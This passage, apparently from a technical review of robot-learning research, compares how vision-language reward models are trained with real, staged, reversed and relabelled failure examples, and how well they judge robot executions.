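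RoboArena has no step-by-step rewards, so Tian and colleagues used GVL to produce them. For each pair of executions that a person had compared, they queried GVL ten times, with enough randomness to get different answers. They kept a set of rewards whose totals ranked the two executions as the person had. They labelled the negative example with the rewards for the worse execution.

Suppose a person preferred execution A, in which the nuts landed on the plate, to execution B, in which some spilled. If one query gives A a total of 1,500 and B a total of 1,600, the procedure discards that query. If another gives A 1,700 and B 1,200, B's rewards become the labels. The procedure doesn't check whether B's rewards drop when the nuts spill. Even if GVL ordered the pair at random each time, there would be a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one of ten independent queries agreed with the person.

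To test each prompt, Tian and colleagues added up the rewards for each execution and counted how often the execution with the higher human score also had the higher total. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Added to the prompt | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Failure descriptions | Little or none |
| Descriptions and video frames | About 8% on pick-and-place and on pushing and pulling; no improvement on tool use |
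| Descriptions, frames and step-by-step rewards | About 10% on pouring and tool use |

In the simple tasks, failures were usually easy to see because the robot took the wrong object, missed its grasp or put the object in the wrong place. A frame showing the mistake was enough to help GPT-5 recognise it. In tool use, a robot could appear to make progress while doing something a person would reject. In one video, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper partway through, and GVL lowered its score sharply at that point only when the prompt included step-by-step rewards.

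Even with the improvement, GVL was far from reliable on the hardest tasks. Without examples, the three reward models Tian and colleagues tested ordered 52% to 62% of tool-use pairs correctly. If the 10% gain means ten percentage points, GVL still ordered more than a quarter of these pairs incorrectly.

### Were the examples separate from the test?

Tian and colleagues don't say whether they kept the failure examples separate from the test executions. They took the descriptions from comments on the same tasks used in the test, and the step-by-step rewards from pairs in the benchmark. Another reward model needs a goal image, so they took one from a successful execution and removed that execution from the test. They don't report doing the same for the failures.

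Each task had between two and six executions. If a task had only two and the worse one became its example, removing that execution from the test would leave no pair to compare. If it stayed in, GPT-5 would be scoring an execution whose frames and low rewards were already in its prompt, and could have ordered the pair correctly by copying those rewards. Examples from other tasks would avoid this problem, but the procedure as described matches examples to tasks.

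The result for text alone is somewhat reassuring. The descriptions hardly helped, even though they also came from people who had watched executions of the test tasks, so knowing which failures to expect was not enough. But a labelled video also shows whether that particular execution failed, which a general description does not.

The experiment also did not test prompts with positive examples. Step-by-step rewards show the model how to use the scale from 0 to 100, and rewards for a successful execution might have taught it this too. Separating the effect of seeing failures from the effect of learning the scale would require comparing prompts with equal numbers of labelled frames from successes, from failures and from both, all taken from executions not used in the test.

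The test was also small, with only 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks. If each pouring task supplied one pair, ten percentage points would be three pairs, although tasks with more executions supply more pairs. The test also measured only whether the model ranked executions correctly, not whether it would accept them as successes. If a failure in the prompt lowers the blue cup's score from 95 to 85 while the red cup stays at 90, the order becomes correct, but a success threshold of 80 still accepts both.

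### Turning examples into a better instruction

Examples can also improve a prompt without appearing in it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used labelled demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. Its method, Demo2Reward, needs three demonstrations for each simulated task and used ten for a task on a real robot. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes five frames of a video and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.

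The method turns each demonstration into many short clips. All of them start at the beginning, and each ends one frame later than the previous one. Clips that end before the task is complete are negative examples, and the rest are positive. A second VLM then reads the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The software keeps the new version if it improves the score:

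score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of negative clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of positive clips that it accepts. Because the true positive rate has a small weight, one additional percentage point of false positives lowers the score at least as much as losing every true positive. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything therefore scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01. To avoid getting stuck on such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each, and chose the best result.

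The table gives the judge's error rates before and after the search on four simulated tasks.

| Task | False positives | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

When given the original instruction for putting a nut on a peg, the judge accepted unfinished attempts more often than finished ones. In a preliminary experiment with a reward at every step, a robot trained on this task collected more and more reward but never succeeded.

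These error rates come from the same clips that guided the search, so they don't measure how well the new instructions work on other executions. Some of the instructions contain conditions that are not part of the task. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a visible green dot near the spout, and an alternative for closing a box requires the box to be lifted off the table. Such conditions may fit three demonstrations but fail on other executions.

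The rewritten instructions did help robots learn. They raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. After around 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was about 20% higher than with the original instruction, averaged over three training runs.

Tian and colleagues found little benefit from text descriptions, but they put them in the prompt without first checking that they improved the judge's answers. Demo2Reward tests every rewrite on labelled clips and discards any rewrite that doesn't help. The two experiments also used different models and measures, so this check may not be why their results differ.

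The search needs negative clips, because an instruction to accept everything would get a perfect score on positive clips alone. However, all the negatives are unfinished parts of successful attempts. They can teach the judge not to accept too early, but none shows a robot finishing the task with the wrong object.

### Showing the model a success

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried putting a demonstration in the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B saw ten frames of a successful attempt, then five frames of a new one, and judged whether the new attempt had succeeded. On the two tasks tested, with five training runs each, robots learned less well from these judgements than from judgements made without the demonstration. Using the full video or asking for a written explanation also made learning worse. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that longer prompts make the task harder for the VLM. If so, adding failures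 to the prompt could also make it harder, but they did not test this.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with a stronger model and only three images. VLMeg, their method in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, gives GPT-5.5 the initial frame, a reference frame showing success, and one frame from the robot's attempt. The objects start in different places each time, so a video generator fine-tuned on three to five expert videos takes the actual initial frame and generates a video of the task being completed. The last frame of that video is the reference.

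A small image encoder compares the robot's frames with the end of the generated video. GPT-5.5 judges the most similar frame only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.95. Otherwise, the attempt gets no success reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the reference frames on 20 images from a simulated faucet task, 10 showing successes and 10 showing failures. In the failures, the arm was in nearly the same pose as in a success, but the faucet handle had not moved. Accuracy was 100% with the references and 42% without them. The 42% figure is presumably an average over repeated queries, since 42% of 20 is not a whole number.

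The references stopped working when the arm's pose differed from the expert's. On another 20 images, GPT-5.5 accepted two of the ten failures and two of the ten successes as successes, so its answers gave no information about the outcome. This is why VLMeg selects the frame that looks most like the generated success. A possible drawback is that a robot that puts the cup on the plate and then knocks it off could still receive the reward for the earlier frame.

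VLMeg's prompt contains a negative example as well as a positive one, because it labels the initial frame as the state before completion. The initial frame was an especially useful negative for the failed faucet images, since the handle was in the same position in both. Liu and colleagues removed the initial and reference frames together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Some of their prompts also describe near misses in words, such as a button that is only partly pressed. These examples might not help GPT-5.5 reject the blue cup.

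A much larger test, covering 1,101 executions, used positive examples with a newer model. About 60% of the executions were unsuccessful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, gave GPT-6 Astra frames from one successful demonstration of each task, each labelled with its progress. The labels define the progress scale, which an instruction alone does not. Without them, for example, touching a drawer's handle could count as 20% progress or 60%.

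GPT-6 Astra placed the final state in the correct third of the progress scale for 80.9% of the executions. Given two frames from the same execution, it correctly identified which showed more progress, or that they were about equal, 81.5% of the time for successful executions and 66.7% for unsuccessful ones. There was no run without the demonstration, so its effect is unknown. The smaller Yuheng model, which has 4 billion parameters and learned from both failures and successes, received the same reference frames. It scored 78.7% on successful executions and 69.3% on unsuccessful ones.

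## Where do the negative examples for general reward models come from, and what does each kind teach?

Training a general reward model on examples of failure affects every score it later gives, whereas failures in a prompt affect only one answer. This training takes tens of thousands of executions or more, and most available recordings show a robot succeeding, so researchers manufacture many of their negative examples.

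### Why robot datasets contain so few failures

Most large robot datasets were collected for policies to imitate, and a policy gains little from imitating mistakes. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gave the highest possible score to every demonstration it took from this collection. Some newer datasets include failures. RoboMIND has about 5,000 from real robots, annotated with their causes (Liang and colleagues).

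A reward model trained only on successes can fit its training data by labeling every attempt a success. Progress labels vary more, but they allow a similar shortcut. Frame t of a successful video with T frames is usually labeled t/T, so a model that can tell how much time has passed can predict the label without checking what the robot has accomplished.

The table applies the main sources of negative examples to a robot that should put the red cup on the plate.

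| Source | Example | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video played backwards | The robot lifts the red cup, then the video reverses | Undoing progress lowers the score | Accidents that look different from a reversed success |
| Shortened video | The video stops with the red cup above the plate | An unfinished task is not a success | Attempts that finish in the wrong state |
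| Changed instruction | A success with the red cup, now labelled "put the blue cup on the plate" | The video has to match the instruction | Clumsy or failed movements |
| Staged failure in a simulator | The gripper drops the red cup on the way | What physical mistakes look like | Mistakes that nobody programmed |
| A policy's own failure | The policy puts the blue cup on the plate | Mistakes that policies make | Mistakes that this policy doesn't make |

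### Videos played backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by reversing part of a successful video. If a video of a robot picking up a cup reverses just after the grasp, the robot appears to let go of the cup and move away.

The software plays the video up to a random frame, then plays k frames backwards. Each frame keeps its original progress label in both directions. In a ten-frame video that reverses after frame 6, the labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three. Zhang and colleagues also mark the position of only the first frame, to make counting harder.

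The training objective is regression on progress, which penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the label. With o for the frames of a video that matches instruction c, and o′ for the frames of an unrelated video, the loss for unreversed videos is

L = Σ_t [R(o₁, …, o_t; c) − t/T]² + Σ_t R(o′₁, …, o′_t; c)²

The second sum trains the model to predict zero progress when the video shows a different task. Reversed videos add a similar sum, with labels that fall as the video plays.

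Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on 17 simulated tasks that were absent from its training data. For each task, the model scored two failures, two near-successes and two successes by policies at different stages of learning. The rank correlation between its scores and the correct order was 0.82 when the training data included both reversed videos and paraphrased instructions. It fell to 0.56 without the reversed videos and almost as far, to 0.62, without the paraphrased instructions, which vary the wording but add no failures.

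A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the gripper setting it down along the same path, whereas a cup that slips out of the gripper falls, tips over and may roll away. Liang and colleagues make the same point about dropped objects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some reversed videos are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because the model will never have to score such videos. Their argument doesn't cover accidents such as drops, which the model will have to score.

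Reversed videos also never show the robot holding the wrong object. Mismatched videos could, but the software picks them at random, so it is more likely to pair an instruction about the red cup with a video of a drawer than with one of a blue cup. The model can reject the drawer video without learning anything about colour.

An hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. One of the tasks was to put an orange cup on a red plate. A person told the robot when it had succeeded, because the range of ReWiND's scores varied too much between new tasks for a fixed threshold to work.

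### Shortened videos and changed instructions

Lee and colleagues use a five-point scale, from no relevant change in the scene (1) to a final state that meets every requirement (5). They chose it after finding, on three simulated tasks, that policies learned faster from learned progress scores than from a learned yes-or-no reward. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score and were easier for people to apply consistently.

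They produced RoboReward's artificial negatives in four steps:

1. The software took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, and a language model corrected the spelling of the instructions.
2. A VLM described each video in detail. Language models then used the description to write new instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all.
3. The software also cut successful videos at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction.
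4. A VLM checked each new example against the five-point scale and discarded those whose scores didn't fit.

For example, a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot can count as a partial success at placing the pepper on a shelf, or a complete failure at cleaning the pot. Lee and colleagues also added robot attempts from RoboArena that people had scored, many of which had failed. The resulting dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in more than one set, and people checked every test example.

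A generative VLM usually learns such scores by classification, with the loss

L = −log p(y | video, c)

where y is the correct score from 1 to 5. Suppose the training set contains the red-cup video twice, once with its original instruction and a score of 5, and once with "put the blue cup on the plate" and a score of 1. A model that ignores the instruction must give the same answer both times. The best it can do is to assign a probability of 0.5 to each score, for a loss of 0.69 per example. A model that checks the instruction can reduce the loss to zero.

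If the changed instruction names a blue cup but there was none on the table, the model can reject the instruction because the cup is missing, without learning to identify which cup moved. The most useful videos for relabelling therefore show both cups. The scale allows a score of 4 when the result misses only one minor requirement, so if the pipeline treated colour as minor, the model would learn to give the wrong cup nearly full marks.

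Shortened videos usually stop while the arm is still moving or holding something, so a model could learn that a still arm and an open gripper mean success. It would then count the task as done when a robot puts the cup down beside the plate instead of on it and withdraws.

Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, with and without the artificial negatives. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance in points from the correct score.

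| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena executions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same plus changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training on the RoboReward data without artificial negatives made the model worse on the whole benchmark than it was before. The model probably learned from thousands of successful demonstrations to score too generously. A shortage of RoboReward data can't explain the drop, since the original model had been trained on none of it.

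However, most parts of the benchmark come from the same pipeline as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of artificial negatives. The RoboArena part contains failures of real policies, and the artificial negatives made almost no difference there. All three trained versions had already learned from real RoboArena failures, so the experiment doesn't show how well artificial negatives would substitute for them.

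The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested (0.665), followed by the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini (0.691). RoboReward's error varied widely between robots, reaching 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to it. At the end of each attempt, the robot received a reward from a person, RoboReward, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

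| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's scores were good enough to teach both tasks, though a person's scores were better. No robot learned from a version of RoboReward trained without negative examples, so the experiment shows the value of the whole model but not how much the negatives contributed. In simulation, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies (correlation 0.83).

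### Failures staged in a simulator

A simulator can produce accidents that editing a successful video can't. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, divide a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturb one of these phases:

- To cause a collision, they switch off the software that plans a path around obstacles.
- To cause a missed grasp, they shift the target so that the gripper closes on air.
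- To cause a fall, they rotate the gripper at random while it carries the object.
- To cause a jittery execution, they add a little noise to the joints at every step.

They also have the robot recover from some collisions and finish the task. The software checks that each disturbance had the intended effect, because a badly aimed gripper sometimes catches the object anyway.

The simulator also supplies the labels. Labeled progress rises until the red cup falls and declines afterwards. In a recovered execution, labeled progress drops at the collision and then rises again. The reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, predicts the current progress and the type of failure, if any.

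The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, of which 12,481 come from this procedure and the rest from other datasets. Training with failures reduced the average error in progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.131 to 0.081. Some of this improvement may come from training on more data. Failures make up about two-thirds of the episodes, counting jittery and recovered executions as Fang and colleagues do, and there is no sign that extra successes replaced them in the version trained without failures.

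The test also used the same rules for scoring failures as the training data. These rules set by convention how quickly progress should decline after a missed grasp, and a model trained without failures cannot learn that convention. On recordings of real robots, the full model's error was 0.259, about three times its overall error but still below the original Qwen3-VL's 0.532.

With DenseReward as an additional reward, a real robot's success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. These rates come from ten trials per task, so the differences are two and three trials.

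None of the disturbances makes the robot pick up the wrong object. The simulator tracks which cup is which, so it could easily send the gripper to the blue cup while the instruction still specifies the red one.

### Failures that policies make by themselves

Policies make mistakes that nobody planned, and Tian and colleagues call for more investment in recordings of them. But elapsed time can't be used to label progress in failed attempts.

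Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid this problem by comparing executions. If one robot put the red cup on the plate and another dropped it, the first execution was better, and nobody needs to decide whether the second was 40% or 60% complete. Robometer watches both videos and outputs a number z. With σ for the sigmoid function, σ(z) is the probability that the first is better. The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains a success classifier, with y equal to 1 if the first really is better and 0 otherwise:

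L_pref = −[y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))]

The full objective adds a loss for progress and a loss for recognising success:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

Robometer learns from three kinds of video pairs. Some show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the video that matches the chosen instruction is preferred. The rest pair a successful video with a partly or fully reversed version of it. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

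Robometer's training data contain about 1.06 million recordings, but only about 140,000 of them, or 13%, come from datasets that include failed or poor attempts. Roughly 73% of those 140,000 come from simulators. For one dataset, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replayed successful demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Real robots supplied about 38,000 of the 140,000, which is less than 4% of all the recordings. Robometer has many more real failures to learn from than earlier models, but most of its failures are still simulated.

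To measure the effect of the comparisons and the failures, they trained three versions of the model and tested each on new recordings from three universities, some of them of robots that were not in the training data. The first column of results shows how closely the scores followed time in successful videos. The second gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well the scores ranked failed, poor and successful attempts at the same task. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

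| Version | Correlation with time in successes | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there were no ties, these values of τ would mean the three versions ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of the pairs correctly. All three did almost equally well on successful videos, so a test that used only successes would not have shown the improvement.

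The larger gain came from training the model to compare, with the same base model and recordings. That gain may still depend partly on negatives, since the comparisons rank reversed videos and executions of other tasks lower. The further gain came with the failed executions. They make up at most 13% of the recordings, so the extra quantity of data probably explains little of that gain. In a smaller experiment with simulated tasks, τ rose from 0.74 to 0.92 when failures were added, but this also more than doubled the training data, from 1,709 to 3,638 executions, which could explain some of the increase. Policies also learned two new simulated tasks faster with the reward model trained on failures.

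In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failures on a larger scale by running a pretrained policy, π0.5, on 85 tasks in two simulators. Their dataset has 124,354 executions, of which 85,969 are failures. Although these failures are simulated, they are the policy's own mistakes rather than staged ones.

A Gemini model annotated 29,500 of the executions with what went wrong, when it happened and whether the robot recovered, and people reviewed the annotations. The 36 types of failure include not following the instruction, which is the kind of negative example the cup task needs. In one example, the policy handles the wrong object when it should be placing soap.

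Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model to predict progress and success, and another to predict the type and outcome of any failure as well. The second model's reward at step k is

r_k = A_k − A_{k−1} + d_k S_k − p_k − d_k q_k

A_k is the predicted progress, S_k is the predicted success, and d_k is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before then. The penalties p_k and q_k depend on the predicted type of failure and on which requirements remain unmet. If the model detects that the robot has grasped the blue cup, it can subtract points immediately.

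On five simulated tasks, the policy's average success rate started at 38.0%. It rose to 40.0% with the simpler reward, 40.8% with the simulator's own success signal, and 50.6% with the penalties. Both reward models had learned from the same failures, and the simpler one estimated progress slightly better, with an error of 0.086 against 0.096. The 10.6-point gain over the simpler reward therefore came from naming and penalising the failures, not from more negatives or better progress estimates.

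### Earlier frames as negatives

A recording of a success also includes moments before the task is complete. *Large Reward Models* uses only these moments as negative examples. It takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labels each frame with its position in the video, from 0 to 1. The recordings come from 24 sources, including robots, people and simulators.

Three copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL each learn a different reward. The contrastive reward is +1 if the current frame looks closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it looks further away. The progress reward is one of 11 values from 0 to 1. The completion reward is 1 if the frame shows the finished task and 0 otherwise. The table compares each copy with the original Qwen3-VL and gives the success rate of a policy trained with the new reward on simulated tasks.

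| Reward | Measure | Original → trained | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Rank correlation with frame order | 0.257 → 0.296 | 56.6% |
| Progress | Average error | 0.378 → 0.302 | 58.9% |
| Completion | Accuracy | 69.2% → 69.4% | 57.0% |

The policy succeeded 55.6% of the time before this training and 60.7% after training with the simulator's own reward. The gains are small, and each rate comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the three rewards is uncertain. Training with the sum of all three rewards gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. One possible reason is that the contrastive reward can change by as much as 2 from one query to the next, twice the range of either of the others.

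Training barely improved the model's ability to judge whether a task was complete. *Large Reward Models* attributes this to the original model already being good at recognising goals, but an accuracy of 69% leaves much room for improvement. The labels may also be a cause, since the negatives, as in Demo2Reward, are all unfinished parts of successful attempts.

The progress reward was more useful for choosing which recordings a real robot should imitate. On four tasks, it raised success rates by 12 to 80 percentage points, while the original Qwen3-VL raised them on two and lowered them on the other two.

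*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, December 2025) compared several ways of learning from frame order. Earlier studies proposed increasingly elaborate losses, but each used different data and a different base model. Roy and colleagues used the same base model, the image-text matcher SigLIP 2, and the same 132 successful demonstrations of simulated tasks for every loss.

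The simplest was the triplet loss. It takes an instruction with embedding v, an earlier frame with embedding x_i and a later frame with embedding x_j:

L = max(0, S(v, x_i) − S(v, x_j) + α)

S is the similarity of two embeddings, and α is the margin by which the later frame's similarity should exceed the earlier frame's. If the earlier frame has a similarity of 0.22, the later one 0.30 and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.02. The loss is zero once the later frame's similarity is at least 0.10 higher.

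The test used three tasks absent from the training data. For each pair of moments from random and imperfect attempts, the model had to pick the one with the higher true reward, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Objective | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 without further training | 46.9% |
| LIV | 52.1% |
| VIP, adapted to text | 58.1% |
| TCN, adapted to text | 65.9% |
| R3M | 66.4% |
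| Triplet loss | 68.9% |

Roy and colleagues compared a triplet loss with four more elaborate losses, LIV, VIP, TCN and R3M, which they adapted to a common setup. The triplet loss had the highest average, but it led R3M by only 2.5 percentage points. This suggests that differences in data and base models explain much of the apparent progress of earlier methods. None of the losses produced scores that reliably rose during expert demonstrations of opening a door.

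The triplet loss uses earlier frames as negatives, rather than failures. The positive and negative frames both come from a successful demonstration of the given instruction, so the loss can't teach the model to reject a wrong object such as the blue cup. The text version of TCN also uses frames from other demonstrations as negatives, which could teach it to check the instruction. The triplet loss did best in a test of ordering moments within a task, but every pair in that test came from a single task with its correct instruction, so checking the instruction would not have helped. A test with wrong objects might have ranked the objectives differently.

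### More data or a larger model

RoboReward's results show what its training data add to models of two sizes. The table again gives the average error on its benchmark.

| Size of Qwen3-VL | Original model | After RoboReward training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 1.032 | 0.845 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.665 |

Training the smaller model reduced its error by 0.187, while doubling its size without training reduced the error by 0.140. The trained smaller model also had a lower error than the untrained larger one on real RoboArena failures, at 0.806 versus 0.847.

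Robometer separated the effect of its method from that of its data by training its model on RoboReward's examples. That model's τ on Robometer's new recordings was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Both started from the same version of Qwen3-VL, so the difference came from how they were trained. Training on Robometer's own million recordings raised τ to 0.64, but that dataset has more successes, robots and failures, so the increase can't be attributed to the failures alone. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.47, slightly below the smaller one.

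The base model made the biggest difference. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained ReWiND's much smaller network on Robometer's million recordings, including all the failures, τ was 0.01, no better than random ordering. That network used pretrained encoders for images and text but had no pretrained VLM to connect them.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of executions and the number of tasks separately. When they spread 4,739 training executions over 50 tasks instead of 10, the average error in estimating progress across all 50 tasks fell from 0.176 to 0.126. On the original 10 tasks, however, the error rose from 0.120 to 0.139 because each task had fewer examples. Training on 23,608 executions of the 50 tasks lowered the error to 0.109 on those 10 tasks and 0.096 overall. About seven in ten executions were failures, and the benefit of adding more executions depended on which tasks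 they covered.

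## How accurately do these reward models judge new executions?

The best current models usually pick out the most complete of several attempts, but they often miss the moment when a robot undoes its own work. One common test doesn't reveal this weakness because it uses only successful videos, in which a model could get a perfect score just by reporting how much time has passed.

### What the measures count

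Success accuracy is the share of executions that a model correctly labels as successes or failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a model that accepts every execution scores 0.5. Researchers often report balanced accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for success, but the AUROC does not, because it is the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A model that gives every success 0.95 and every failure 0.80 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.5.

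The earlier test of GVL's prompts measured agreement with human rankings, which is the share of pairs that a model orders the same way a person did. Guessing would give an agreement of 0.5.

Ma and colleagues tested GVL with value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames. The table shows why VOC can mislead. In its example, a robot puts the red cup on the plate and then knocks it off, while a "clock" model ignores the images and raises its score by 0.2 every second.

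| Second | What the camera shows | Correct score | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup on the table | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Gripper lifting the cup | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Cup above the plate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Cup on the plate | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Cup back on the table | 0 | 1 |

If the recording stops after four seconds, both sets of scores have a VOC of 1. Over all five seconds, the clock's VOC is still 1, but the correct scores' VOC is only 0.21. Researchers therefore calculate VOC on successful videos, where progress rises with time, but they can't use those videos to tell a good reward model from a clock.

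Testing whether a reward model detects lost progress requires labels that show when an execution gets worse. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot executions, labels stretches of video by whether progress rises or falls. The paper argues that completion percentages have no common scale across tasks, whereas people can see more directly whether a change brought the goal closer.

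Recall is the share of real falls that a model detects, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for rises and falls. If 90% of changes are rises, a model that always predicts a rise detects no falls but is still 90% accurate, while its Macro-F1 is 0.47.

Researchers also measure how well a policy learns from the reward. But the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) cautions that a better policy does not prove the reward measures progress accurately.

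### Agreement with human evaluators

Tian and colleagues compared the outputs of three reward models with the human scores in RoboArena on 723 real-robot tasks. The models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a fine-tuned VLM that compares the robot's progress with a goal image.

On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52% to 62% on the 47 tool-use tasks, such as erasing a whiteboard. If each tool-use task had only one pair, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so even the best of these tool-use results might be no better than guessing.

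The individual errors suggest that the models reward the appearance of progress. In one recording, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the execution high rewards. When another robot spilled nuts beside a plate, GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores.

Some of the disagreement with people may come from adding up the rewards from every step, which can favour a robot that makes early progress over one that finishes the task. A robot that stays at 50% progress for 30 frames collects 1,500 points, while one that stays at 10% for 20 frames and then at 100% for 10 frames collects 1,200.

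### Is a lack of failure data to blame?

Tian and colleagues attribute the excessive rewards to training data that contain few failures. Recording more failures is slow and can be dangerous, so they ask companies and laboratories to release recordings of the failures their robots already produce. They also call for more simulated failures, more shared testing on physical robots, and benchmarks in which people label the reward at every step.

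Tian and colleagues' direct evidence is that GVL improved when its prompt included failures. The comparison with human rankings does not isolate the effect of exposure to failures, because the three models differ in many other ways. The researchers consider four objections.

One objection is that VLMs have already seen many accidents in images and text from the internet. Tian and colleagues reply that this material doesn't teach a model which robot behaviour people would penalise. A crash video may help a model recognise a collision but not decide how much a light touch on a bowl should matter.

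Another possible explanation is missing sensors. A camera can't measure grip force or register the feel of a plug clicking into place. Tian and colleagues answer that people judged the same executions without touch or force measurements. However, RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and may have seen details that the recordings missed, so their success doesn't show that the recordings contained enough information.

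Measuring how often a reward model accepts failures requires failures to test it on, even if the model's uncertainty estimates could give low confidence to anything unfamiliar. This is a strong argument for collecting failures to test and calibrate models, but it doesn't establish how many failures models need for training.

The remaining alternative is to replace the learned reward with checkable rules. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time, can express a rule such as "the cup must end on the plate and never touch the bowl". These rules are easier to debug but, as Tian and colleagues note, have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. The team expects rules and learned rewards to complement each other.

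### Do detectors trained on failures do better?

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found that general VLMs did better than models trained to detect robot failures, which suggests that failure data alone is not enough. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and had 13 models judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.77. The best purpose-built detector, Guardian, scored 0.63, and RoboReward scored 0.62. All five specialised models that could be compared directly with the models they were built from did worse than those models. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4, so the best score possible today is probably higher than 0.77.

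Accuracy depended more on what the video showed than on the type of robot. Models judged attempts well when the video made clear which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, models tended to predict success. More reasoning did not correct this, but cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

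*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) measured more directly what robot training adds. The model is a 27-billion-parameter VLM fine-tuned on 52,598 successful and failed executions. It takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and outputs the probability that the task is complete at the end.

The table gives balanced accuracy on 268 new executions by the SO-101, a robot arm that also appeared in the training data, and on 459 executions from laboratories and robot setups that were not part of the robot training.

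| Model | Main-camera input | SO-101 | New laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 10 frames | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Robometer | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

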